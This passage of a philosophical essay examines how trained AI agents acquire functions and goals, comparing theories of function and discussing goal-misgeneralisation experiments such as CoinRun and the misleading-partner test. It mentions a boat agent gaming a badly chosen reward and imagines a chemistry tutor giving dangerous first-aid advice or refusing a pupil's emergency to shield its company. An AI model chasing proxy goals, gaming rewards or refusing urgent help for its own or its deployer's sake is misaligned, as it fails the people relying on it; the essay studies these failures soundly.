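Butlin mentions InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained further by reinforcement, using human judgements of its answers, but he doesn't say whether it is an agent. That depends on what counts as one output. If each word is an output, InstructGPT seems to qualify as an agent, because early words affect the input for later ones and the reward depends on the whole sequence. If the whole answer is a single output, the task is like the slot machines, because the answer earns a reward but doesn't affect the next question. Butlin treats whole sentences as the outputs of translation programs, so he might well prefer the second description.

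Current language models are easier to classify, because developers also train many of them by reinforcement on long tasks. A model repairing a program, for example, may read the files, edit one, run tests, read the error messages and try again. It gets a reward if the tests pass at the end. Its early edits affect which messages it reads later, and training makes the choices in a successful attempt more likely. Butlin describes a simple learning method, Monte Carlo control, that also credits each action with the reward that eventually follows. He counts this as sufficient for agency, so by his criterion these language models are agents.

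On Butlin's account, an agent's output is an action only if the right kind of learning helps to explain it. A model's choice to run the tests before handing in its work is probably an action, but its habit of ending sentences with a full stop probably isn't, because that comes from predicting text. In an unfamiliar situation, it may be hard to tell which stage of training produced a response, and so whether to judge the response by the model's goal.

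### Functions that come from use

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, proposes that a network's functions depend on people's purposes rather than on its training. A system has the "deployment function" of doing X if people design, deploy or use it to do X. If a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, answering them is its function, even if it was trained only to predict text.

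This is harder to apply to a network's parts. A clockmaker knows what each gear is for, but engineers generally don't know what a network's individual parts do. According to the same abstract, Hurshman argued in *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024) that these parts therefore don't get functions from anyone's intentions.

The parts of a trained network can still have definite roles. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, describes how OpenAI researchers found groups of neurons in an image classifier that detect curves, though nobody had designed them. The researchers worked out how earlier neurons contributed to these detectors, then reproduced the arrangement by setting the weights of a blank network by hand. The new detectors closely resembled the trained ones.

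In the 2026 proposal, Roman concrete illustrates how people's purposes could give such parts functions. The concrete lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form tiny plates that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know about the plates, but they wanted concrete that would withstand the sea, and the minerals contribute to that by forming plates, so forming plates is their function. In the same way, if people use a classifier to recognise objects and some of its neurons help by detecting curves, then the function of those neurons is to detect curves.

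*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* judges theories by three requirements: a theory should allow parts of a network to malfunction, allow them to misrepresent the world, and suit the explanations researchers want when they study the network's internals. The abstract accepts that etiological functions meet the first two requirements but argues that only deployment functions meet the third, because researchers mostly want to know how parts contribute to the tasks people now use the network for.

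Deployment functions probably don't allow for malfunction. A part has a deployment function if it does something that contributes to the system's function. A curve detector that stops responding to curves no longer contributes in that way, so by this definition it has lost its function and can't be failing to perform it. Cummins's theory has the same difficulty. Under the proposal, a malfunctioning part fails to make its "characteristic" contribution. But a broken part's characteristic contribution is presumably the one that it, or parts like it, made before, which makes history relevant again.

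The argument from researchers' interests is also weaker than it looks. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine SmartCredit, a network that a bank uses to measure loan applicants' creditworthiness. Training adjusted it to match the scores that human assessors had given in millions of old cases. Suppose the assessors were unfairly harsh on people who moved house often. SmartCredit would then give such people low scores too. It would perform the function that training stabilised, which is to agree with the assessors, but fail at the function the bank uses it for, which is to measure creditworthiness. A researcher who wants to predict its mistakes needs to know about both functions.

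Cappelen and Dever ask what makes a state of SmartCredit count as classifying someone as high risk. They suggest that the answer depends on the system's purpose, and list three possible sources of that purpose: the designers' intentions, whatever counts as survival for the system, or the combined system of people and machine. They would choose the option that lets people learn the most from the outputs, but they do not say which that is.

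For a network, survival might mean staying in use. If a bank tries several models and keeps only the one that picks the borrowers who repay most often, the models compete to stay in use, much as Garson's synapses do. The winner could then acquire the function of picking people who will repay, even if its training rewarded only agreement with assessors.

### A tutor receives an emergency message

Suppose a company trains a model to predict text, then uses reinforcement learning to train it to give answers that human raters find helpful. A school deploys it as a chemistry tutor. While balancing an equation, a pupil writes that her brother is having a seizure and asks whether to put something between his teeth. Doctors advise against this, but the idea is old and common.

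Text prediction gives the model an alarming function here. If three in ten replies to such messages in its training text recommended putting something in the person's mouth, a perfect predictor would give that recommendation a probability of 0.3. A model that wrote replies with those frequencies would give dangerous advice almost a third of the time, and would be doing what its first stage of training shaped it to do. The same stage may also have given some parts of the model a more useful function. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that keeping track of how the world works can help a model predict text, so training may select for it. Some internal model of seizures, for example, helps it predict a medical textbook.

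The raters would presumably have preferred an answer that told the pupil to keep her brother's mouth clear and phone for an ambulance. Philosophers who count only recent selection would therefore say that the later training replaced the old function, as swimming replaced flying for the penguin's flippers. But this holds only for the parts that the later training affected. If none of the raters' questions involved first aid, that stage may have left a part that produces the bad advice unchanged, like the weight on "jackpot". Its only function would still be to predict text. A part that links seizures with ambulances may have helped in both stages, and would then have both functions.

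On Garson's and Shea's theories, the parts of one model can have incompatible functions, and neither theory provides a way to combine them. (Garson does not claim that his theory covers artefacts.) Derived functions could give the whole model a single task. If the second stage of training produced a general mechanism for giving people helpful answers, that mechanism has the derived function of giving this pupil a helpful answer, even if no earlier question involved a seizure. This requires that training produced such a mechanism and not a collection of habits that only look like one.

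By Butlin's criterion, whether the tutor has a goal depends on how the company trained it. If the company rewarded it for whole conversations, in which its early replies affected what people wrote next, the tutor is an agent, and its reply succeeds to the extent that such replies tend to earn approval. If the company rewarded each answer separately, as a single output, the tutor has functions but no goal. In either case, a reply that came entirely from text prediction would not be an action.

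Hurshman's argument, as the abstract reports it, would rule out only intentions as a source of functions for the model's parts. Training might still have given a part the function of handling emergencies. On Cappelen and Dever's list, the designers' intentions favour a helpful answer, and so does the combined system of pupil and tutor if its purpose is to get help for the pupil's brother. It is harder to predict which answer survival favours, since the reply that best keeps a tutor in use might be a refusal that protects the company from being sued.

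If deployment gives a model its functions, the model has too many of them. The company designed it to be helpful, the school deployed it to teach chemistry, and the pupil is using it to get help for her brother. Each of these purposes gives it a function, and the theory does not rank them. If the tutor steered the pupil back to the equation, it would fulfil the school's purpose but not hers. The school would surely say that it never wanted such a reply, but it may not have thought about emergencies when it deployed the tutor. To say what the school wanted, we would have to extend its purpose to a case it had not considered, which is the same problem that arose with Alice's robot and the lava.

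## Can an agent be judged without reference to its history?

If a network gets its functions from its training or from the people who use it, nobody can discover those functions by examining the network alone. Two networks could have the same weights, and so behave identically in every situation, while only one had a function that it could fail to perform. Several philosophers find this unacceptable and have tried to define a thing's functions by what it is like now.

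After training, the spam filter's three weights, rounded to one decimal place, are 1 for "prize", −1 for "meeting" and 0.3 for "jackpot", a word that none of the training emails contained. Suppose a faulty disk fills in the weights of a second filter at random, picking each from the 21 values between −1 and 1 in steps of 0.1. The chance of getting the same three weights is one in 21³, or one in 9,261. Programmers wrote the rest of the code for both filters, so only the second filter's weights lack a history. If the weights match, both filters give a spam email whose only telling word is "jackpot" a score of 0.3, which is below the threshold of 0.5, and let it through.

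On the etiological theory, a filter's function depends on its history. The trained filter has therefore failed if training gave it the function of detecting spam in general. The chance filter can't have failed, because its weights arose by chance and so it has no function.

### Swampman

In *On Swampkinds*, Millikan (1996) quotes the best-known case of an agent with no history, which the philosopher Donald Davidson published in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into his exact physical replica. The replica, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference. Davidson held that Swampman cannot recognise Davidson's friends, because it has never met them, and that it means nothing by the sounds it makes. Millikan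 had reached a similar conclusion about an accidental double in 1984, but her reason was that it lacked an evolutionary history.

Most people resist the etiological theory when it is applied to Swampman's heart. The heart pumps, he would die if it stopped, and it seems obvious that it is supposed to pump. In *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, an online conversation between Ramana, Steve and John, Steve calls this a strong intuition. Ramana thinks that anyone who denies the swamp heart a function has missed why Ramana cared about functions in the first place. Bigelow and Pargetter (1987), in *Functions*, extend the worry to a whole world. If a world exactly like ours had come into existence by chance five minutes ago, the etiological theory would imply that nothing in it had a biological function.

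Millikan defends the denial by appealing to what she calls real kinds, groups whose members resemble one another for a good reason, so that studying a few teaches us about the rest. Dissecting one frog teaches a student about frogs in general, because frogs carry copies of the same stock of genes and selection keeps weeding out harmful changes. Swampman resembles Davidson because they have the same inner structure, and the rest of us resemble Davidson because we belong to the same species, but nothing connects the rest of us with Swampman. She concludes that words comparing an individual with its group do not apply to him. He is neither tall nor short, and his heart works neither properly nor improperly, except relative to an observer's interests.

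She also argues that Swampman's present dispositions cannot settle what his thoughts are about. Seeing Davidson's wife might prompt a particular thought in him, but he would not have it if she wore a good enough disguise, and he would have it if he met a convincing lookalike. To say that the thought is about her because of these dispositions, we have to exclude such cases as abnormal, and Millikan sees no way to decide which circumstances are normal without looking at somebody's history. This seems a better argument than the one about kinds. A mismatch differs from a defect only if some conditions count as normal, so anyone who wants to draw that distinction for Swampman needs to say where his normal conditions come from.

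Butlin accepts a parallel result about agency. On his criterion, learning must help to explain an agent's behaviour, so a swampman would not be an agent at first. The swampman would presumably become one gradually as he learned, and so would a chance copy of the Atari-playing program DQN if it kept training.

One commenter on the dialogue doubts that AI safety needs to cover such improbable beings. That is reasonable for a human body or a large network, but the odds of the chance filter are one in 9,261, which is not that improbable. A better defence is that the etiological verdict gives up less than it appears to. Both filters will classify every possible email identically, so someone who only wants to predict their behaviour needs only the weights. But the chance filter has no standard to fall short of. If a fault changed the weight on "prize" from 1 to 0 in the trained filter, it would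 lose something that training gave it, whereas nobody would call it damage if the disk had happened to write 0 there in the chance filter.

Rival theories have to do at least as well. A useful theory of function should allow for malfunction and let us reach a verdict in a situation without precedent. For learned agents, it should also cover artefacts that do not maintain themselves.

### Causal roles

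Robert Cummins's theory defines a part's function by what the part contributes to the system around it, without reference to history. *Dispositionalism and dysfunction* restates his formal definition, which makes a function relative to an analysis, meaning an explanation of how the system has some capacity. The part has the function if it can make its contribution and the explanation relies on that ability.

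Suppose the capacity is to separate spam containing "prize" from genuine email containing both "prize" and "meeting". The weight on "prize" then has the function of raising scores, and the weight on "meeting" has the function of lowering them. This is true of both the trained filter and the chance filter, and it doesn't matter that they are artefacts.

The difficulty is that the theory assigns functions relative to a capacity, and we could just as well analyse the filter's capacity to let jackpot offers through. The weight of 0.3 would then have the function of keeping those offers' scores under the threshold, which it does perfectly. The theory helps explain how the filter came to pass the email, but it gives no reason to call this a failure.

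Malfunction is also a problem for this account, because a part must be able to do something for that to be its function. A pump that stalls for a moment can keep its function, but it loses that function once it can no longer pump. In a footnote to *Functional analysis* (1975), Cummins admits that people may properly say a device's function is to prevent accidents even though it can't prevent them. This usage refers to what someone intended, which he sets aside.

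Some of Cummins's own examples involve unfamiliar surroundings. Some freshwater protozoans have a contractile vacuole, which expels excess water and keeps them from exploding. If people successfully introduced them into salt water, the vacuole would no longer do this, and Cummins thinks we would probably say it had lost its function. But if flying stopped helping pigeons to maintain their species, enabling flight would still be a function of their wings, because pigeons would still fly. So new surroundings either leave a function in place or take it away. On this theory, a trout's gills on a riverbank have arguably lost their function, so there is no mismatch between function and surroundings to diagnose.

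### Propensities and possible worlds

On Bigelow and Pargetter's forward-looking account, a trait has a biological function if and only if it gives its owner a propensity, or standing tendency, that improves the owner's chances of survival. They model this account on fitness. If "the fittest" simply meant "those that survived", saying that the fittest survive would explain nothing. Biologists avoid this problem by treating fitness as a disposition that exists before it has any effects, just as a glass is fragile before it breaks. On this account, a useful new trait has a function before it has helped anything survive, and so does the heart of a creature that came into existence in a swamp a moment ago.

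Any trait can be useful in one place and lethal in another, so they add that the propensity must enhance survival in the creature's natural habitat. When the surroundings change suddenly, we at first go on using "natural habitat" for the old ones, and eventually transfer the term to the new ones. They accept that it is vague when this shift happens. If someone moves Dretske's bacterium south, its magnet keeps its function, but its descendants' magnets lose theirs at some point nobody can specify. But which surroundings count as the old ones depends on history, and Swampman has no history, so someone has to choose a habitat for him.

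An organ's habitat is the rest of the body, which Bigelow and Pargetter describe as a "functioning, healthy, interconnected system of organs". This makes their definition of function circular, because it relies on the word "functioning". Taken literally, the definition also gives no function to a heart that cannot pump, since such a heart confers no propensity to survive. One could ask instead what hearts of its type usually do, but a swamp heart belongs to no species with a usual type. The theory is also hard to apply to a spam filter, which neither lives nor dies. Its nearest equivalent to survival is probably staying in use, and a weight that lets jackpot offers through does little to keep the filter in use.

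Nanay (2014), in *Teleosemantics without Etiology*, argues that any theory of function based on types goes wrong. On the etiological theory, a heart's function depends on what other hearts did. But the most plausible account of what makes those things hearts is that they have the function of pumping blood, so the theory has to assume functions in order to define them. Nanay therefore defines function for each individual item. Roughly, a trait x has the function of doing F if doing F would contribute to the organism's fitness. More precisely, x has that function if some fairly close possible worlds (ways things could have gone) where x does F and this contributes to fitness are closer to the actual world than any where x does F and this does not contribute. He excludes the actual world itself from the comparison.

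This allows for malfunction, because a heart that cannot pump would still help if it did. Swampman's heart also has the function of pumping. Capraru's *Teleological functional explanations* reports that, for artefacts, Nanay replaces fitness with the users' goals. The two filters then get the same verdict if both have users. If the weight on "jackpot" added 0.5 or more to the score, the filter would catch the email, as its user wants. So the weight's function is to add at least 0.5, and the weight is malfunctioning.

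This reasoning gives a definite answer about an email without precedent, but it calls things broken too readily. Nothing has damaged the weight on "jackpot". It is only less useful than it might have been, and by this reasoning anything that could easily be more useful is broken. Nanay tries to prevent this by requiring the possible worlds to be relatively close. Wiggling his ears would help him if it killed approaching predators, but no close world is like that. But a world where one weight is 0.5 instead of 0.3 hardly seems remote. He adds that what counts as close depends on what we are trying to explain, which leaves much of the judgement to the person doing the explaining.

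### Systems that keep themselves going

In the dialogue, Steve distinguishes a hammer, which has a function because of other people's intentions, from things that have a function "for themselves", because the system they belong to benefits. Organisational theories develop a similar idea. Their defenders include Wayne Christensen and Mark Bickhard, and also Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno. According to Capraru, these theories all hold that a trait has a function because it helps a wider system containing it to persist, and the system's persistence in turn ensures the trait's. For example, a heart pumps blood, which keeps the body alive, and the living body maintains the heart.

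Under this theory, Swampman's heart counts as having a function within a few beats. Capraru classes the theory as arguably etiological, since it also explains why a trait is there, but the history it requires may be only seconds long. The theory can be applied clearly in an unprecedented situation, because a part either still helps the system to last or does not. For example, once someone moves the bacterium south, its magnet no longer helps it to last, so the magnet has no function there.

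The theory excludes some things that plainly have functions. Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez object that it cannot explain what sperm and eggs are for, because these cells produce another organism and do nothing to preserve the one that made them. Capraru adds the example of the parasite *Toxoplasma gondii*, which changes the behaviour of infected mice in a way that helps the parasite spread. The change does not help the mouse, or the mouse and parasite as a system, to survive. Under the theory, a stopped heart also seems to lose its function, since it no longer does anything for the body.

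Neither spam filter has a function on this theory, because catching spam does not keep a filter in existence. Even if we treat the filter and the office that uses it as a single system that keeps itself going, the weight on "jackpot" would not have failed by the theory's standard, because the office would last just as long with a few jackpot offers in its inbox.

### Purpose as compression

Ramana holds that evolution explains how such improbable things as hearts came to exist, but not what it is about a heart that makes it have a function. John proposes an answer based on data compression. Sometimes the shortest program that produces some data has the form

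argmax over x of objective(x), subject to constraints(x)

which means "find the x that does best on this objective within these limits". If a program like this is much shorter than any other kind, the data are well modelled as the result of optimisation for the objective.

Steve tests the idea on driftwood. Suppose he spends decades collecting pieces that fit together into a sphere with almost no gaps. John says the pile has a purpose that the scattered pieces lack. It would have the same purpose if the pieces had washed up together by chance, because a pile like that is far more likely to come from someone choosing the pieces than from accident. If the pieces drift apart, the advantage of describing them as having a purpose shrinks until they look like any other driftwood.

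Steve objects that a rock also compresses well if one knows the laws of physics and how the rock began. John replies that the compression has to go beyond what the observer's existing knowledge already allows. His main example is a network that has learned to play Go. One could state the network's size and what it was optimised to do, then list whatever this leaves out, including the effects of its random starting point, instead of listing the weights. Since only the weights matter, a network that had the same weights by chance would have the same purpose as the original.

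On John's proposal, even the trained spam filter has no purpose, because it is too small. Its three weights have 9,261 possible settings, so 14 bits are enough to write them down, and stating an optimisation problem in any ordinary programming language takes more than that. The proposal is more useful for a network with a million weights, where it can easily account for malfunction. If a fault sets one weight to zero, the shortest description becomes "the best weights for Go, except for this one", and it takes only about 20 bits to say which one. But the list of exceptions also contains weights that training never reached, and it doesn't distinguish them from the damaged ones.

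A general objective such as winning at Go applies to positions that have never arisen. It is also shorter than "win at Go, except in positions of this kind", so preferring shorter descriptions could rule out contrived rivals such as quus, as natural properties do for Millikan. But the length of a program depends on the language, and in a language with a single word for quus, addition would need the longer description. Ramana and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of language and background knowledge makes purpose partly relative to an observer. Steve also wonders whether they have lost what they were looking for, since "well modelled as optimised to pump" may not amount to "supposed to pump". Ramana suggests that a heart is supposed to go on working because it works for things people care about. If so, the standard comes from people's interests, and we use compression only to work out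 where to apply it.

With the etiological theory added for comparison, the answers are:

| Theory | Does it allow malfunction? | Does it give a verdict without precedent? | Does it apply to an artefact that does not maintain itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etiological (Millikan) | Yes | Yes, if some properties are more natural than others | Yes, if selection or training shaped it |
| Causal role (Cummins) | Only a passing lapse | It explains the behaviour but does not grade it | Yes |
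| Propensity (Bigelow and Pargetter) | Not in an item that has lost the ability, unless its type sets the standard | Yes, once someone settles the natural habitat | Only with a substitute for survival |
| Modal (Nanay) | Yes, perhaps too readily | Yes, once someone settles which worlds are close | Yes, through its users' goals |
| Organisational (Mossio and others) | Not in a part that has stopped contributing | Yes, by whether the part still helps the system to last | No |
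| Compression (John) | Yes, as an exception to the best solution | Yes, if one short objective stands out | Yes, if it is complex enough |

### The dilemma of ahistorical theories

Several of these answers require someone to decide which conditions count. Fabian Hundertmark argues in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* that this decision reintroduces history. He criticises theories that use functions to explain what mental states are about but define functions without reference to the past. He argues that all such theories rely on dispositions, often implicitly.

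For every disposition, we have to decide which of the actual surroundings to hold fixed and which to replace with standard ones. A sugar cube wrapped in cling film would not dissolve if someone dropped it in water, but it is still soluble, because a soluble thing is one that would dissolve under standard conditions, which do not include cling film. We treat a knight's armour differently. We hold it fixed, so a knight in armour is not vulnerable, even though he would be without it.

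Suppose first that what an organism's states represent depends on its actual body and surroundings. On Timothy Schroeder's theory, roughly, a brain state represents something if the brain would correct the state whenever it failed to match that thing. The visual system can't make such corrections in a pitch-dark room, so visual states there would represent nothing, yet people can still have visual hallucinations in the dark. On Nanay's theory, a state that guides action represents something if carrying information about it would contribute to fitness. An animal with no mates left still acts, but it may be unable to do anything for its fitness, so the states that guide its actions may represent nothing on this theory.

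If standard conditions count instead, we have to specify them. Hundertmark argues that they must include a healthy body, properly connected, in suitable surroundings. To describe that, we have to say that everything is working as designed. In an organism, "designed" plausibly refers to natural selection, so the theory would depend on history after all.

Nanay's reply to what he calls the Problem of Stupid Actions is a good test of this argument. In his example, someone throws a hand grenade at him, and he catches it and dies. He could catch it only because his brain accurately represented its position and size. But this information did nothing for his fitness, so his theory seems to imply that the state didn't represent the grenade's position. Nanay answers that what the state represents depends on close possible worlds, not the actual one. He would have needed the same information to duck,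 but in the actual world the state is "connected to the wrong beliefs/desires".

But a world where the man catches the grenade a split second later, and also dies, seems closer to the actual one than a world where he wants to duck. Nanay can say that the explanatory context makes the world where he wants to duck the relevant one. Nanay then needs a reason to correct the man's desires but not his perception. Fitness doesn't provide one, because the man would also have survived if he had misjudged the grenade's position and it had flown past him into a ditch. By Nanay's own test, misjudging the position would then be a function of the state too. To rule this out, Nanay seems to need some idea of how perception and desire are meant to work together, as Hundertmark says.

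The example supports Hundertmark up to that point, but his last step, from "as designed" to "as selected", is less secure. He calls it only plausible and allows that standard conditions might have a different source. He also mentions theories on which a function depends on what items of a type do, but Nanay's objection to types applies to them, and Hundertmark doubts that they would help Swampman.

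The same choice arises for the filters. If every email arrives encrypted, neither filter can find any words. We want to say that the encryption stops them from doing their job, not that they no longer have one, so we must count encrypted email as non-standard. We must also decide whether an email about a jackpot is non-standard. If it is, the filter is intact and mismatched; otherwise, it was never very good at catching spam. For the trained filter, we can check the training emails, none of which mentioned jackpots. We can't do this for the chance filter, which has the same weights but no training history.

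An artefact, unlike Swampman, can also get a function from its users, because they can say what they need. If an office manager installs the chance filter today and tells her staff that it is there to catch anything a sensible secretary would delete, it has failed with the jackpot email, just as the trained filter would have. Deployment functions are assigned in this way and do not depend on where the weights came from. If she keeps the chance filter because it catches the "prize" emails, and deletes other filters that do not, it will also acquire a history of selection, as the bank's winning model did, even though nobody trained it.

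## If several goals fit an agent's training, which one did it learn?

A frog feeds by snapping at small dark things that move. Suppose that wherever frogs evolved, all such things were flies. Every successful snap then caught both a fly and a small dark moving thing, so the frog's history fits two functions equally well. Neither category is contrived in the way quus is, so we can't use Millikan's appeal to natural properties to decide between them.

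The philosopher Jerry Fodor argues in *Against Darwinism* that this is a problem for anyone who explains function by selection. If a process selects frogs that catch flies, and all the flies around are "ambient black nuisances", it has also selected frogs that catch ambient black nuisances. But selection *for* catching flies is not automatically selection *for* catching ambient black nuisances, even if the two always occur together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers who use functions to explain what thoughts are about generally mean what something was selected for. They therefore need to distinguish selection for catching flies from selection for catching ambient black nuisances.

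Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, illustrates the difference between selection *of* and selection *for* with a child's toy. *From Toys to Games* describes the toy as containing balls of different sizes and colours and four platforms, each with smaller holes than the one above. Suppose the smallest balls are all green, and only green balls reach the bottom when the toy is shaken. There has been selection *of* green balls but selection *for* small size, because the balls fell through due to their size and a large green ball would have got stuck.

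Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini later claimed that if two traits always occur together in a population, there can't be selection for one and not the other. Sober (2010) rejects their argument in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*. The toy shows why the claim looks wrong, since the holes sort by size even when size and colour match perfectly. Fodor accepted that an experiment could separate such traits. In a reply that the writer Steven Poole quotes on his blog, he says we could find out whether selection favoured white bears for being white or for matching their surroundings by studying cases where the two differ, such as white bears somewhere orange. He objected that the theory of natural selection does not draw the distinction by itself.

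Sober's distinction works for the toy because only one property of a ball affects whether it falls. The frog is harder because two properties of a fly matter. Its dark, moving appearance triggers the snap, and its nutrients keep the frog alive. The frog would go hungry if flies lacked either one. Asking which property made the difference therefore gives two answers, just as we had two rules for the hoverfly, one about his retina and one about females.

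### The moved coin

Experimenters can do to a trained agent roughly what Fodor suggested for the bears. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) did this with CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The agent starts at the left of a level, has to avoid obstacles and enemies, and earns 10 points for touching a coin, which is the only reward. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent trained on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million steps and became good at reaching the coin. The experimenters then put the coin in random places the agent could reach.

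The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles. This is goal misgeneralisation. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses this example to distinguish it from goal misspecification, where the training objective fails to capture what people want. The boat that circled for points had a badly chosen reward, but the CoinRun agent's reward was correct, since the agent earned points if and only if it got the coin.

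An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes run into it, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. Their agents missed the visible coin slightly less often than this, even when the coin was at the end of every training level, so seeing it may have had some small effect. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment with another training algorithm and found that the agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible.

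When Langosco and colleagues put the coin at a random position in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it much more reliably. Randomizing its position in more levels helped further.

Sober's distinction partly answers the question of what training selected for. The game checks whether the agent has touched the coin, so touching the coin earned the reward, just as being small got the balls through the holes. Being near the wall is more like being green, since it went along with the result but didn't cause it. Running right is harder to classify because it is how the agent got to the coin. Even if we settled what training had selected for, we would still have to test the agent to learn what it does when the coin is moved.

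### Corners, colours and keys

Langosco and colleagues found the same pattern in a maze game where the agent is a mouse looking for cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they put it elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. They also trained mice with the cheese placed randomly within a region around the corner, and the corner's location still influenced the mice unless the region was quite large.

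In a second maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in a random place each time, so it could not rely on location. The experimenters then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where it had to cross the line to reach the gem. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether the designers cared about colour or shape, and the training reward did not distinguish between the two.

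In the third game, the agent collects keys to open chests. Opening a chest uses up one key and earns a reward, while collecting a key earns nothing. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The ratio was reversed in the test levels, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it was already carrying.

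Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys was easier to learn because it happens more often than opening chests. As in Butlin's account of DQN, a key can acquire value from the reward it leads to, and it may keep that value in a level with more keys than the agent needs.

### Two definitions

To define goal misgeneralisation, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions in an episode. On one explanation, the system is an "agent" pursuing some goal R. On the other, it is a "device" that follows a fixed rule d for responding to what it observes. They calculate how probable each explanation makes the trajectory:

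p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R), summed over goals R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d), summed over rules d

Here η is the prior probability of each goal or rule. A policy has misgeneralised its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agent is greater than p_device on average over its trajectories there.

The experimenters tested the definition on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. The calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that the system was an agent when its paths led efficiently to where the goal used to be, and 0.07 when they wandered at random until they happened on one memorised route. Both results are correct, but the experimenters had constructed the paths to imitate the two kinds of failure, and a trained network may produce paths that fit neither pattern as neatly. The calculation also quickly becomes impractical in large environments, so the conclusion about CoinRun is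 based on observing the agent's behaviour.

Shah and colleagues avoid these probabilities. They count a model as capable of a task if people can quickly tune it to do the task well, compared with training it from scratch. They count its behaviour as consistent with a goal if it achieves that goal well without any tuning. Goal misgeneralisation then occurs when, in the new setting, three things are true:

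- The model has the capabilities it needs to achieve the intended goal.
- Its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal.
- Its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

This definition also covers systems that do not learn from rewards. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as "q + f". In each example, the computer asked for the values of two unknowns before giving the answer. When asked to evaluate 6 + 2, Gopher replied "What's 6?" It behaved as if its goal were to ask at least one question before answering, a goal that fitted every example.

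The two definitions can disagree. Suppose the coin has been moved to a ledge that the agent could reach only with a kind of jump it never needed in training, and the agent runs past the coin to the end of the level. The agent gets a low reward but is clearly pursuing a goal, so Langosco and colleagues' definition counts this as goal misgeneralisation. If the agent could not quickly learn the jump, Shah and colleagues would say that it lacked a capability. Their verdict is more useful to someone deciding what to fix, because changing the agent's goal would not get it onto the ledge. But they don't specify how quickly the agent must be able to learn, and they call their definition of capability provisional.

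### A misleading partner

Shah and colleagues also tested an agent that other researchers had trained to learn from demonstrations. The agent moves through a simulated 3D landscape and has to visit coloured spheres in the correct order, which changes between episodes. It gains reward for a correct visit and loses reward for an incorrect one. In training, it often had a partner that visited the spheres in the correct order and sometimes disappeared partway through. The agent learned to follow the partner and remember the order. It received no direct reward for following, although it was separately trained to predict the partner's position.

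The testers then gave the agent a partner that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following the partner and losing reward, and it scored far worse than a policy that moved at random. It could observe its losses, so it had the information it needed to stop. The partner misled the agent much as the bar magnet misled Dretske's bacterium.

For comparison, the testers turned the agent's view upside down. The agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. It misbehaved in both tests, but it still showed its skill only in the first, where it crossed a landscape full of obstacles to keep up with its partner.

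To distinguish a wrong goal from a missing ability, a tester can look for skills that the agent still has in the new situation. The tester should also be able to name another, nontrivial goal that the agent achieves nearly as well as possible. Staying in a corner, for example, is a trivial goal for an agent that is stuck there. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, the tester also needs to check whether the agent could do the intended task after a little extra training.

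The distinction can be less clear in agents that set their own targets. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that such an agent has to judge whether it can reach a target, and that this judgement is itself an ability. If the agent gets better at rejecting targets it cannot reach, it should make fewer errors of both kinds.

### Why one moved coin is not enough

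Moving the coin makes it unlikely that the CoinRun agent's goal is to reach the coin, but it leaves several other goals. Langosco and colleagues' method updates the probability of each goal by Bayes' rule:

η(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) · η(R)

Suppose we first consider the goals "reach the coin", "reach the end wall" and "move right" equally likely. We then see the agent run past the coin to the wall. If an agent with the first goal would do this 1% of the time, and an agent with either of the others 90% of the time, the probabilities of the three goals become about 0.6%, 49.7% and 49.7%. Repeating the test with the coin somewhere else would do little to distinguish the last two goals.

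Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through, to test whether it had learned to move right or to reach the wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right. So "move right" describes its behaviour better than "reach the wall".

The training method has two parts, an actor that chooses the actions and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. In the levels with the permeable wall, the critic's estimate was highest when the agent was just in front of the wall, but the actor kept the agent moving. The two parts had apparently learned different substitutes for the coin. If we ask which goal the system learned, we may have to say which part we mean, though only the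 actor decides what the agent does.

The agent's behaviour with the permeable wall still fits more than one goal. For example, the agent always started on the left, so it may have learned to move away from its starting point. We could test this by starting it in the middle of a level, but each new test can only distinguish between goals that someone has thought of.

### More varied training

The obvious remedy is to train the agent in situations where the intended goal and its rivals require different behaviour. In Shah and colleagues' version of CoinRun, varying the coin's position within the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to learn to find coins anywhere. They also trained agents to collect apples while monsters chased them, with shields available for protection. Agents trained in 25-step episodes rarely saw a world without monsters, and in longer episodes they kept collecting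 shields after destroying all the monsters. Agents trained in 100-step episodes switched to collecting apples once the monsters were gone.

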